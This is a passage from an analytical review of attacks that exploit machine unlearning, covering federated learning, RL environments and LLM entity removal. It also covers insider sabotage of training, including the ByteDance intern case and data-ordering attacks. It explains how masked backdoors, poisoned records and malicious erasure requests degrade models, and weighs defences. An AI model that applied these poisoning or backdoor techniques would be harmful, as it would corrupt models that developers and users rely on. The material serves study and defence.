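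A customer who sends malicious updates would seldom be selected for a training round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that research on poisoning in federated learning assumes far too many malicious clients. Some earlier attacks assumed control of up to 25 per cent of clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 per cent realistic for attackers who alter only the data on a device, and 0.01 per cent for attackers who take over the device and send any update they like. Even when the server used plain averaging, the first kind of attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent at that share, and the second reduced it to 82.9 per cent. With a cap on the size of each update, the loss was below one percentage point.

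These experiments tested attacks on the model's general accuracy during training and did not include erasure requests. The argument about numbers is convincing for attacks in which malicious clients must outweigh honest ones in the average. It is much weaker for the copying attack, which needs only one client because the unlearning procedure causes the damage.

Even without an erasure request, one client can stop all further learning when the server uses plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this happens once the server selects a client that has multiplied its update by an enormous number, because that update outweighs all the others. Large systems are safer mainly because they select only a few of their clients per round. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 each time, it picks a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. A single phone among a billion,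 with 5,000 picked each time, would take part about once in 200,000 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point, so a model ruined late in training can still count as nearly undamaged.

Ye and colleagues' attacker takes part in every round, which is realistic only in small federations. For these, Shejwalkar and colleagues raise a different objection, that the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals, which have signed contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and would risk legal liability by attacking. This is a good reason to doubt that a bank would sabotage its partners, but a weaker reason to trust every employee who runs its client software. Such an employee could return the model unchanged for months without breaking into anything, and if anyone noticed, it might pass for a software fault.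 The same employee would probably need a manager's approval to withdraw the bank from the federation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues only briefly mention insiders at the firm running the system. They suggest that an attacker controlling more than a tenth of the clients would more plausibly be "an app insider". Such an insider would probably also control the server, which would put them outside the usual threat model. Someone who controls the server can change the shared model directly and does not need copied updates.

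### Defending the shared model

A cap on the size of updates does not stop a client that sends exact copies, because an update of zero passes any cap. *FedMUA* (2025), which presents a different attack through malicious erasure requests, has a defence with the same gap, since it shrinks updates only from clients whose updates are unusually large in the early rounds. A size limit should catch near-duplicates more easily, because they start from random parameters and the attacker deliberately keeps them far from the shared model's. This is a guess, as Ye and colleagues do not report testing a cap.

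The server can also check the result before adopting it. In Ye and colleagues' set-up it holds its own test data, and no operator would overlook a fall from 98 to 18 per cent. The server could discard the damaged model, restore a saved copy and retrain without the client. It could not keep using the saved copy as it is, because the erasure request would still be open.

The lasting harm is then the resources spent on retraining. For MNIST with five clients, Halimi and colleagues report that reaching 98.13 per cent accuracy took 453 megabytes of traffic with retraining and 167 with their own method, so an attacker who forced the federation to retrain instead of using that method would have added less than 300 megabytes. The burden could be serious for a large model, and Ye and colleagues consider retraining often impractical when there are many clients. *FedUP* (2025) adds that malicious clients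 might trigger unlearning repeatedly, so that the shared model never stabilises.

### Copying a training environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error inside an environment, usually a simulation. The environment has states, actions, a transition function that determines which state follows each action, and a reward function that scores each step. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be a point for each parcel delivered. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Developers often train one agent in several environments so that it can handle varied conditions.

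Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as changing the policy so that the agent earns as little reward as possible there, while its rewards elsewhere stay the same. This differs from making the agent behave as if it had never trained there, since an agent may do well in an environment it has never seen.

The attack exploits a definition of erasure under which the agent learns to fail in the erased environment. The attacker copies a victim environment, M_V, gets the copy, M_A, into the training set and asks the owner to erase it. An agent that learns to fail in the copy will tend to fail in the original as well, which is the attacker's goal.

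Ye and colleagues tested this in a grid world, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. They compared retraining with two faster methods. Decremental reinforcement learning lets the agent collect experience in the environment it is meant to forget, then fine-tunes it to do worse there. In the poisoning method, which the owner uses here for unlearning, the owner alters that environment and retrains the agent in it so that the agent learns the wrong lessons. The table shows average rewards for an agent trained with DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action.

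| Erasure method | Erased copy | Victim environment | Remaining environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 53.42 | 53.55 | 53.91 |
| Retraining from scratch | 52.05 | 51.53 | 52.45 |
| Decremental, exact copy | 41.38 | 42.21 | 52.72 |
| Decremental, near-duplicate | 43.62 | 47.55 | 53.66 |
| Poisoning, exact copy | 40.25 | 41.45 | 52.63 |
| Poisoning, near-duplicate | 42.14 | 48.67 | 53.51 |

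With the decremental method, erasing an exact copy lowered the reward in the victim environment from 53.55 to 42.21, or by about a fifth. Erasing a near-duplicate lowered it to 47.55, or by about a ninth. These losses are much smaller than the collapse of the federated models, but they are harder to notice. The rewards in the remaining environments hardly changed, so an owner who checked only those would see nothing wrong.

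The attacker can exploit retraining in a different way. The retrained agent still earned 52.05 in the erased copy, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the attacker could present this score as evidence of a failure to forget, much as the engineer did with her photographs.

### Erasing the original as well

An owner who finds that M_A is a copy of M_V might decide to erase both. With images, that helped an owner who retrained, but with environments it achieves the attacker's goal, because the detected original is the victim environment. With the decremental method and an assumed perfect detector, the agent's reward in the victim environment was 43.12 when the owner erased both, compared with 47.55 when the owner erased only the near-duplicate. Removing the victim environment from the training set and erasing the copy gave nearly the same result, 43.25.

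Retraining without either environment still produced an agent that earned 51.22 in the victim environment, about nine points more than the agent that had "forgotten" an exact copy of it. In this case the faster method removed what the agent had learned from the copy and also trained the agent to do badly.

That conclusion may not carry over to other algorithms. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with DDPG, which uses one network to choose actions and another to judge them. Before erasure, the agent earned 48.48 in the victim environment. Erasing an exact copy with the decremental method lowered this to 41.24, almost the same as the 41.32 earned by an agent retrained without the victim environment or the copy. For DDPG, the attack therefore lowered the agent's score about as much as never having trained there. Erasing a near-duplicate left 46.23, slightly more than the 45.15 after ordinary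 retraining. In the tests of erasing or removing the original, the "before" figures for DDPG repeat those for DQN, which makes the losses look about five points larger than they were.

These results all come from one toy environment, and Ye and colleagues do not report how much the rewards varied between runs. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The fall of about eleven points after erasing an exact copy is harder to attribute to chance, since it also appeared with the poisoning method and when the owner erased two environments instead of one.

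### What regular access has to include

Ye and colleagues' remark about "an internal attacker with regular access" concerns this attack alone. They offer it to show that copying an environment is practical and do not define regular access, but their method implies what it would have to cover:

| Step | What the attacker needs | When an outsider could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the victim environment | Its code, or enough access to reproduce it | The environment is public |
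| Disguise the copy | The agent's learned policy, to run in both versions | The owner has released the agent, or a similar one is available |
| Put the copy into training | Permission to add environments | The owner trains on environments from a public collection |
| Have the copy erased | A claim to the copy that the owner accepts | The attacker published the copy under their own name |

An attacker who copies a training environment exactly does not have to disguise the copy. To make a near-duplicate, the attacker trains a generator that changes the transition function, so that the same action in the same state may lead to a different state. The attacker then runs the agent's policy for a fixed number of steps in both environments and checks that the total rewards are close. The attacker needs this policy before the copy enters training, so it has to come from an earlier version of the agent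 or a similar agent. An employee who routinely evaluates agents between training runs would have one, and an outsider working with a public environment could train a substitute.

Ye and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the rewards can drift apart:

difference in total reward ≤ γ / (1 − γ)² × D × R

D is the average difference between the two transition functions, R is the largest average reward available in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 90 × D, and the most an agent could earn in total is 10. Changing the transitions by 0.01 can therefore shift the total by at most 0.9. Once D passes about 0.11, the limit exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing, so an attacker who wants to disguise the environment more heavily has to run the policy to see how much the total changes.

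The generator's published training objective also does not explain by itself how the near-duplicates came to differ from the original. It minimises the absolute difference between the reward gap and the transition gap. Both gaps are zero for an exact copy, so an exact copy already has the best possible score.

Regular access helps least in the last step. The right to erasure covers personal data, and a grid world contains none. An employee who builds an environment at work probably has no right to withdraw it, because the employer would normally own it. If the employee can run the deletion tool, they can erase the victim environment directly without needing a copy. An outsider who uploads a copy to a public collection has a slightly better claim, but only to the copy, and the owner may well ask where it came from.

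Ye and colleagues assume that the owner honours the request. A contractor who builds simulations for the owner under licence may come closest to meeting all four conditions. As part of the job, the contractor could see the owner's environments and test agents in them. The contractor could then deliver a near-duplicate as new work and later withdraw the licence.

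## Poisoned data whose effect changes when records are erased

An attacker who can add and withdraw records can use one batch to hide another. The first batch trains the model to behave harmfully, and a second batch of masking records cancels that effect, so the trained model passes its tests. The attacker then asks the owner to erase the masking records, and the harmful behaviour appears.

The toy classifier from the discussion of duplicates, whose trigger works if w is above 0.5, also covers this case. Suppose n harmful images pull w towards 1 and m masking images pull it towards 0. Training then minimises

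n(1 − w)² + mw² + 10w²

and the minimum is at

w = n / (n + m + 10)

With 600 images of each kind, w is 600/1,210, or 0.496, so the trigger fails. Retraining without the masking images raises w to 600/610, or 0.984, and the trigger works. If the attacker adds 1,200 masking images instead, w starts at 0.331 and the backdoor is better hidden, but the owner has to erase at least 611 of them before the trigger works, compared with 11 when there are 600.

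The engineer's copies caused trouble because erasing them changed almost nothing. Masking records cause trouble because erasing them works.

The idea goes back to *Hidden Poison* by Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), who crafted training records whose harmful effect appeared only after unlearning. Their attack made a classifier fail on a target the attacker chose. Most later work combines masking with a backdoor, so the attacker can cause the failure on any input by adding the trigger.

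### A masked backdoor in federated learning

*Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted masking to federated learning. Five clients, one of them malicious, trained an image classifier together. The malicious client added backdoor images and masking images to its own data. The backdoor images made up at most about 1.7 per cent of all the training data. After training, the malicious client asked the server to erase the masking images. The server either retrained from scratch or used FedEraser, a faster method that adjusts stored updates to approximate training without the erased data. The table shows how often the trigger worked, in per cent.

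| Data and network | Before erasure | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24.08 | 96.95 | 90.36 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.87 | 91.96 | 68.55 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 21.55 | 99.32 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR10, VGG-16 | 11.33 | 91.02 | 49.23 |

Retraining gave the attacker the best results here, although it had defeated the client that returned copies of the shared model. Retraining also changed ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point in all four cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

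The retraining figures, however, measure an ordinary backdoor attack. Once the masking images are gone, the malicious client is poisoning the new model with backdoor images, as it could have done from the start. Masking delays detection, because the model looks nearly clean when the owner tests it before release. The owner could repeat every backdoor test after each erasure, but this only helps if the tests work. Lu and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, which missed an unmasked backdoor and raised a false alarm on a clean model. Its failure to find the masked backdoor is therefore little evidence of how well the masking worked.

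Defences that limit the influence of unusual updates during training did not stop the attack either, and one made the backdoor harder to notice before the attacker activated it. When the server took the median of the clients' updates instead of the average, the trigger worked on only 6.55 per cent of CIFAR10 images before erasure but on 96.33 per cent afterwards.

Lu and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and the main pattern holds across several networks and unlearning methods. With an averaging rule called FedProx, the paper reports an accuracy of about 97.5 per cent for one CIFAR10 experiment and 84 per cent for one MNIST experiment, whereas in every other result accuracy is higher on MNIST. Two blocks of figures were most likely swapped by mistake, which would not affect the conclusion.

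The more important assumption Lu and colleagues make is that most of the malicious client's data belongs to the class that the trigger is meant to produce. A specialist hospital might have such data, but the owner of one phone among millions would have much less influence, and Lu and colleagues accept that the attack would be harder in that setting. The client may also not need an erasure request. The server never sees the client's images, so the client could drop the masking images during a late training round. It would need the request only after training has ended.

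*ReVeil* (2025) applies masking in a setting where an owner collects users' data in one place. The attacker prepares the poisoned and masking records offline, needs no access to the owner's model and can withdraw only their own contributions. A customer could carry out this attack if the firm trains on customers' uploads.

One countermeasure would be to erase everything the requester contributed, which would remove the harmful and masking records together. It would also discard useful data from honest people who wanted to withdraw only one picture. An attacker could evade the rule by using two accounts, and an engineer who loads records for the firm might be able to attribute the two batches to different customers.

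### Requests that contain only ordinary records

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) introduces an attack called UNCLEAN, which a firm could not detect by screening erasure requests for signs of manipulation because the request contains nothing suspicious. The attacker adds a faint trigger to images from more than one class and leaves their labels correct, so the model forms only a weak link between the trigger and the target class. The attacker then requests the erasure of unaltered images from another class, which strengthens the link.

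Across four image datasets, the trigger worked on about 27 per cent of images before erasure and on 47.6 to 94.2 per cent afterwards, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. After Fisher forgetting, the noise-based method that had little effect in the duplication experiments, the trigger worked on 88 to 93 per cent of images.

Arazzi and colleagues tested five approximate unlearning methods but not retraining. On CIFAR10, Fisher forgetting reduced accuracy on the erased images from 78.8 per cent to zero. A retrained model would normally still recognise many of them, unless the request had removed a whole class. Retraining would also keep the altered images with their correct labels, and these images had kept the trigger weak before the erasure. The backdoor might therefore never activate if the owner retrained.

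The paper also gives two different figures for how often the trigger worked on CIFAR10 before erasure, 28.3 and 39.1 per cent. It first describes the attacker as having access to the whole clean training set, but elsewhere as controlling one source of data. An engineer could fit the first description, while the second could also fit an outside contributor. The difference matters because hiding the trigger before erasure depends on which images the attacker alters. When the researchers chose them at random, the trigger already worked on at least 86 per cent of images before any erasure.

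The most effective defence was I-BAU, which finds small input changes to which a model is unusually sensitive and trains the model to ignore them. On CIFAR10 it lowered the attack success rate after erasure from 92.7 to 59.4 per cent, so the trigger still worked more than half the time. Accuracy on the remaining data rose from 70.2 to 80.1 per cent.

*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) found a similar weakness in screening. Its harmful erasure requests consisted of benign data, and none of the passive poison detectors tested on CIFAR10 caught them. Such detectors look for unusual records, but the harm here comes from how erasing normal records changes the model.

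### Erasing a backdoor after using it

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, reversed the order, with a backdoor that works from the start and that the attacker later removes by requesting the erasure of some poisoned records, for example before an audit. They tested two approximate erasure methods, first-order unlearning, which makes a few small corrections to the model, and UnrollSGD, which changes it more. ImageNet-10 is a set of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. All figures are percentages.

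| Data and erasure method | Trigger works before | Trigger works after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, first-order | 98.36 | 25.12 | 94.34 | 90.05 |
| CIFAR10, UnrollSGD | 98.36 | 4.42 | 94.34 | 82.93 |
| ImageNet-10, first-order | 79.33 | 13.70 | 85.92 | 78.25 |
| ImageNet-10, UnrollSGD | 79.33 | 0.00 | 85.92 | 71.67 |

The attacker erased only 250 CIFAR10 images. If the stated poisoning rate of 5 per cent refers to the whole training set, about 2,250 poisoned images remained. A model retrained from scratch on the remaining data would learn the trigger again, though Song and colleagues did not test this. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) studied owners who have found only part of the poison. Retraining without that part undid 40.68 per cent of the poison's effect, because the model learned the trigger again from the remaining records.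 Their own approximate method undid 93.72 per cent. An attacker who wants a backdoor to disappear therefore needs the owner to use an approximate method or to erase every poisoned record.

The attacker would also leave traces. Erasing 250 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images should barely affect accuracy, so a fall from 94 to 83 per cent would prompt an investigation. The same damage explains part of the backdoor's disappearance, since UnrollSGD also reduced the success rate of COMBAT, an existing backdoor attack not designed to be removable, from 98.53 to 17.56 per cent.

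An erasure request also creates a record of who made it and when, and an owner who keeps earlier versions of the model can still test them for the trigger. But honouring the request means deleting the poisoned files, which may be the best evidence of how the backdoor got into the model. Removing a backdoor this way would be especially useful to an employee, because their account loaded the files and they have a job to lose.

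### Attacks that begin with the request

Some attackers add nothing to the training set. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who asks the owner to erase images that were never in the training set. The owner then runs gradient ascent on those images to raise the model's loss on them, and the attacker searches for images on which this also makes the model worse at everything else.

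With an attacker who could read the model's parameters, the attack reduced accuracy to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR10, where guessing would give 10 per cent, and to 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Without access to the parameters, it still reduced accuracy to 8.5 and 1.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues searched over many attack settings and measured the largest drop, so a single attempt might do less damage.

The attacker without the model's parameters has more access than the label "black-box" suggests. At each step of the search, this attacker learns how badly the model would perform after erasing a candidate set of images. An outsider could not normally get the model's owner to run hundreds of trial erasures and report the results, but an employee who can run the deletion tool on a copy of the model could do it alone. Outsiders can instead prepare the images on a different model, and Huang and colleagues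 found that such images sometimes also work on the target model.

Huang and colleagues tested six ways to defend against this attack by checking that the requested images were in the training set. None could filter out malicious requests made of slightly altered training images without seriously impairing the handling of honest requests. Requiring an exact match, for example, would reject a request from someone who had re-saved a photograph in another format. If the owner still has the training set, though, it could use the request only to find the matching stored record and then erase that record instead of the submitted file, so the attacker's alterations would never reach the model.

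A limit on the size of erasure requests would have to be very strict to block these attacks. Huang and colleagues tested requests of 10 to 100 images, and even 100 is only 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10's training set. Such a strict limit would force the owner to process honest requests in many small batches, and an attacker could still spread one set of images over several requests.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that uses only genuine requests. In its scenario, the model's provider accepts requests to remove entities, such as people, brands or social groups. A language model may store unrelated entities in overlapping ways, so removing one can damage the model's knowledge of another. To damage a target without naming it, the attacker requests the removal of other entities, called proxies, whose storage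 overlaps with the target's.

A separate language model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. In the strongest case, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the targets' average score fell from 0.850 to 0.281. The proxies' average fell less, from 0.787 to 0.382, so the attack did more harm to the targets, which nobody had asked to remove, than to the proxies named in the request. Across all the main experiments, the targets lost 0.331 on average, compared with 0.052 when the researchers instead requested the removal of the same number of random entities, which is good evidence that the choice of proxies matters.

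An attacker can choose proxies without access to the target model's parameters. Using a smaller model from the same family, Li and colleagues lowered the targets' scores on Qwen-2.5-7B by 0.090 to 0.168, roughly half as much as with full access. But the attacker's choice of targets is limited. With 10,000 removable entities to choose from, the method found proxies for only 63 targets in the dataset on social groups, and with 100,000 it found them for 86.

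Li and colleagues propose a defence called SAUP. The provider lists the entities it wants to protect and checks each erasure request for overlap with them. After erasure, it retrains any protected entities that were damaged while trying to keep the requested entities suppressed. This can undo part of the erasure. In one LLaMA experiment on general facts, erasure lowered the proxies' score from 0.830 to 0.294, and the defence raised it to 0.585, reversing more than half of the requested forgetting. On Qwen, the proxies' scores rose by no more than 0.075.

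Questioning the model after deletion was less reliable. Asking for a definition of each entity missed between 25 and 35 per cent of the targets that the overlap check had marked as vulnerable. Combining three kinds of question reduced the share missed to between 5 and 18 per cent. Some of the missed targets may not have been damaged, because the overlap check only predicts harm.

### How much the attacker has to know

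*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) classifies attackers by what they know about the system and about the training set. A "system-agnostic" attacker has no access to the model, an "output-aware" attacker sees its answers, and a "parameter-aware" attacker can read its parameters, as an administrator could. A "blind" attacker knows nothing about the training set, while others know its contents or can add to it. An outsider could be both blind and output-aware.

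The attacks need quite different combinations:

| Attack | Adds records first | Knowledge of the system | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | Only what every client receives | The client's own data |
| *ReVeil* | Yes | None | The attacker's own records |
| Arazzi and colleagues | Yes | None, as the attacker trains a substitute model | One source or the whole set |
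| Song and colleagues | Yes | Roughly the type of network | A small share that the attacker can alter |
| Huang and colleagues | No | The erasure method, plus parameters or the results of trial erasures | Some training records |
| Li and colleagues | No | Parameters, or a related model | None |

Huang and colleagues report that their attack can remain very effective even when the attacker lacks the training records or full knowledge of the erasure method. None of the six attacks strictly requires an employee, but parameters, training records and trial erasures are easier to get from inside the firm, unless the owner has published the model.

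Jasiorski and colleagues found that some approximate erasure methods fail even when the attacker has no skill. Erasing a random 5 per cent of CIFAR10 with Fisher forgetting reduced accuracy from 95.27 to 10 per cent. Erasing 25 pictures of deer reduced it from 91.51 to 61.68 per cent on average, though the result varied widely between runs. Retraining from scratch lost almost no accuracy, even with 30 per cent of the data removed.

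The paper concludes that an attacker who can read the model's parameters is much stronger than a blind one, but its evidence is thin. One experiment on MNIST compared erasing 25 images selected by the model's scores with erasing 25 images of the digit 7. With a method that estimates and subtracts each record's influence, average accuracy was 10.89 per cent after erasing the selected images and 90.89 per cent after erasing the 7s. With Fisher forgetting, the accuracies were 82.37 and 84.28 per cent, a small difference. An attacker could also select images by their scores without reading the parameters, so the experiment mainly shows the value of seeing the model's outputs.

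The proposed defence, called healing, keeps some data in reserve. When the owner erases a record, healing trains the model further on the remaining data and a similar record from the reserve. After the deer erasure, healing raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 66.76 per cent in a representative run to 91.41 per cent, slightly above the 90.97 per cent of a model retrained from scratch.

This requires the owner to reserve data and do more computing. In the experiments, 30 per cent of the training data was held back. The best result took three passes through the data, compared with five for retraining from scratch, so approximate unlearning lost much of its saving in computing. The reserve may not be necessary. When the other approximate method was the starting point, training on the remaining data alone gave 91.21 per cent, the best result in that comparison.

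The owner can also reduce the computation that exact erasure needs by dividing the training set among several models, combining their answers and retraining only the models trained on an erased record. With three models, accuracy on CIFAR10 was 94.63 per cent, against 95.27 for a single model. Exact erasure avoids the errors of approximate unlearning, on which Huang and colleagues' attack and the proxy attack depend. It does not help against masked backdoors, which it activates.

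### Who may ask for erasure

In most of these experiments, the owner carries out every request. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, only the person whom the data concerns has the right to erasure, and only on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or data that is no longer needed. The right has exceptions, including some for legal obligations and scientific research. Under Article 12, an owner with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity may ask for more information. The owner may also refuse a request, but has to show that it is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

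Identity checks do little against an attacker who contributed the masking records, because that person really is the contributor. The engineer's friend was in a weaker position, having to claim a stranger's photographs. Article 17 covers only personal data, which excludes pictures of frogs and trucks, so an attacker relying on it would need records about themselves, such as photographs of their own face. To have other records erased, the attacker depends on a contract or on a service that lets users withdraw any upload.

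The proxy attack fits Article 17 least well. Li and colleagues' attacker can request the removal of any entity from a pool of up to 100,000, and some attacks used sixteen proxies for one target. Under Article 17, each proxy would have to be a person making their own request. The attack is more realistic if the provider has a generous removal policy or if an employee compiles the list of entities to remove.

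Owners also have some freedom in how they respond to an erasure request. It is unclear whether any large developer removes individual records from a trained model on request, and Huang and colleagues describe wider use of unlearning as a future possibility. A developer might delete the stored record and leave it out of the next model. That would still activate a masked backdoor, but only when the next model is ready, and it would not trigger attacks that rely on approximate unlearning. A developer that only blocked certain answers would not activate any of these attacks.

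### An employee with the deletion tool

An employee who runs the deletion tool can erase records without satisfying Article 17 or inventing a requester. If nobody compares deletions with requests, the employee can erase masking records that they loaded months earlier, or remove a backdoor after using it. They can also do harm without any poisoned data, by erasing the only pictures of a rare road sign or by choosing the records whose removal does the most damage. With a copy of the model, they can test many erasures and choose the most harmful.

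The owner can make this harder by requiring every deletion to match a request in a log that the tool's operator cannot edit, and by having a second person approve each deletion. These controls would stop an employee from deleting records at will, but they would not stop one who arranges for a friend to submit a genuine request to delete the friend's own data.

The remaining safeguard is to test the model after each erasure and restore the previous version if something has gone wrong. The owner would need to test each class separately and look for triggers again, because masked backdoors barely change overall accuracy and the loss of one rare class may not show in it. The owner would also have to keep the previous model for a while, even though it still carries the influence of the records the owner has agreed to erase.

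## The ByteDance sabotage case and attacks through training code

The best-known public case of an insider disrupting a developer's training involves an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Chinese media call it a "poisoning", but the accusations concern code and running programs, so it was not data poisoning in the technical sense.

### What ByteDance alleged

ByteDance told all staff in a notice on 5 November that an intern surnamed Tian had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt training runs for a research project in his own team. The company said he did this because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the notice in *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*.

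ByteDance dismissed him in August and left further discipline to his university. The public learned of the case in October through posts on Chinese social media. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) recounts that the posts accused an intern of planting harmful code on the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in training, and then sitting through meetings about the faults as if he knew nothing. Some posts put the damage at 10 million dollars or more and the number of GPUs at over 8,000. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that his actions had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

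TechNode reported that in November the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted a suit in which ByteDance demanded 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars), 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) called a claim this large against an intern unusual. ByteDance had reason to play down the harm in October, when customers were reading the rumours, and to stress it in November, when it was seeking damages. The two positions are compatible, since a research project can waste a lot of computing without affecting any product.

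Tian repeatedly denied the allegations during the investigations, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. He said that another intern was responsible, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*, and 聯合新聞網 adds that he complained to the police about false rumours. All three accounts rely on people inside ByteDance, so the public knew of his denial mainly through the company that was suing him. Weeks later, a paper on image generation with Tian as first author won a prize at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper came from a collaboration between Peking University and the same ByteDance department, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*.

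According to the most specific technical claim, which remains unconfirmed, Tian made training results fluctuate by putting code into a model the team shared, and a ByteDance engineering team could not find the cause.

### The ruling and Tian's admission

ByteDance won its case but was awarded only a sixteenth of the sum it sought. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, relays a Bloomberg report on the ruling, which ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. According to a second Phoenix article, 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), ByteDance's appeal was under way in mid-October 2026.

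Tian, who now runs a start-up, no longer denies interfering. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He said this was wrong and that he saw it as a "vigilante act". In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said he had asked GPT to write a program to stop or stall the other intern's program. He denied competing for computing power and said he had objected to how the intern treated other people.

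A document circulating among people who say they witnessed the events gives a different account. It describes four months of disruption to a research project using around a hundred GPUs and a strategically important video generation project, and says the disruption also affected infrastructure staff outside the research group. Phoenix checked the public profiles of three signatories and found that all three had interned at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on the video project. This is good evidence that they were in a position to know what happened, but it does not confirm what they say about Tian.

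| Point | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 | The company confirmed it |
| Tian interfered with another intern's programs | He admits it |
| Tian broke his contract | A court found so; ByteDance's appeal is pending |
| Duration | Disputed: isolated occasions (Tian), June and July (ByteDance), four months (former colleagues) |
| Motive | Disputed: resources (ByteDance), another intern's conduct (Tian) |
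| Harm to a second, strategic project | Former colleagues allege it |
| 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars | Rumour, which ByteDance denies |

A hundred GPUs running day and night for four months provide about 288,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, that is 576,000 dollars, or a little over 4 million yuan. Even if the research project lost every hour, its computing would come to about half of what ByteDance demanded. The rest would have to come from the second project, staff time or other losses. The 4 million yuan is also about eight times what the court awarded, which suggests that the award did not rest on the former colleagues' version of events. But a sum for breach of contract may have nothing to do with measured losses.

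Stopping a colleague's program requires an account on the same machines and permission either to interfere with other people's work or to edit files their programs use. An outsider would have had to break in first, but an intern may have had this access because the team shared its machines and code.

### A deletion that ended in prison

A less famous Beijing case went further in court. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong report, describes an engineer surnamed Wang who worked on AI-generated short dramas. In July and August 2024, his department told staff three times to move their data to another server cluster before the department lost its right to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the messages.

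On 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster with his old password. He tried to list the files of the company's AI games department, and when the system was slow to respond, he used administrator rights to delete everything in the directory and then went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes were gone, including years of training material and in-house models. Training stopped while the company tried to recover the data.

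Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had promised an acquaintance use of his employer's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for that person's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. It also ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and his appeal failed.

Unlike the allegations against Tian, these facts have been examined in a criminal trial and an appeal. The case is a weaker example of routine access, because Wang no longer had work to do on that cluster. He could delete the files because nobody had closed his account or removed its administrator rights.

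### Changing only the order of the data

Someone who can edit training code can also change what a model learns without stopping or delaying any runs, which is harder to notice than stopped programs or missing files. Researchers demonstrated three ways of doing this between 2017 and 2021.

The least conspicuous attack through training code leaves every data record unchanged. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model after each small batch of data. The batches normally come in random order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) studies an attacker who controls only that order.

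The order of training records affects the result even in a model with a single number, w. Suppose w starts at 0, ten records pull it towards 1, ten pull it towards −1, and each record moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. If the two kinds alternate, beginning with a pull towards 1, w ends at −0.05, close to the balance point of 0. If all the records pulling towards 1 come first, w ends at −0.42. The data are identical, but the last records have more influence because no later records offset them.

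Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole batches and also moved records between batches, choosing the order by measures such as how badly the model did on each record. In the harder setting, the attacker cannot see the model during training and ranks the records with a substitute model instead. They found that one pass through the data in a harmful order could slow learning or undo earlier progress.

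They also used order to plant a backdoor. The attacker works out how a batch of images carrying a trigger would adjust the model, and then looks for a batch of real, unaltered images that would adjust it in nearly the same way. In symbols, the attacker chooses the real batch B that minimises

‖∇L(B_trigger) − ∇L(B)‖

where ∇L is the list of adjustments a batch calls for. The trigger never appears in training. Because the attacker can only choose among real images, the match is imperfect, and planting the trigger directly should usually produce a stronger backdoor.

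Searching the data store for poison would not reveal this attack. The owner could instead fix the random seed, the number that determines the shuffle, before training and recompute the order afterwards to check it. An attacker who chose the seed could still try many and keep the most harmful one, but random shuffles are very rarely as lopsided as a deliberate sort.

### Changing only the loss calculation

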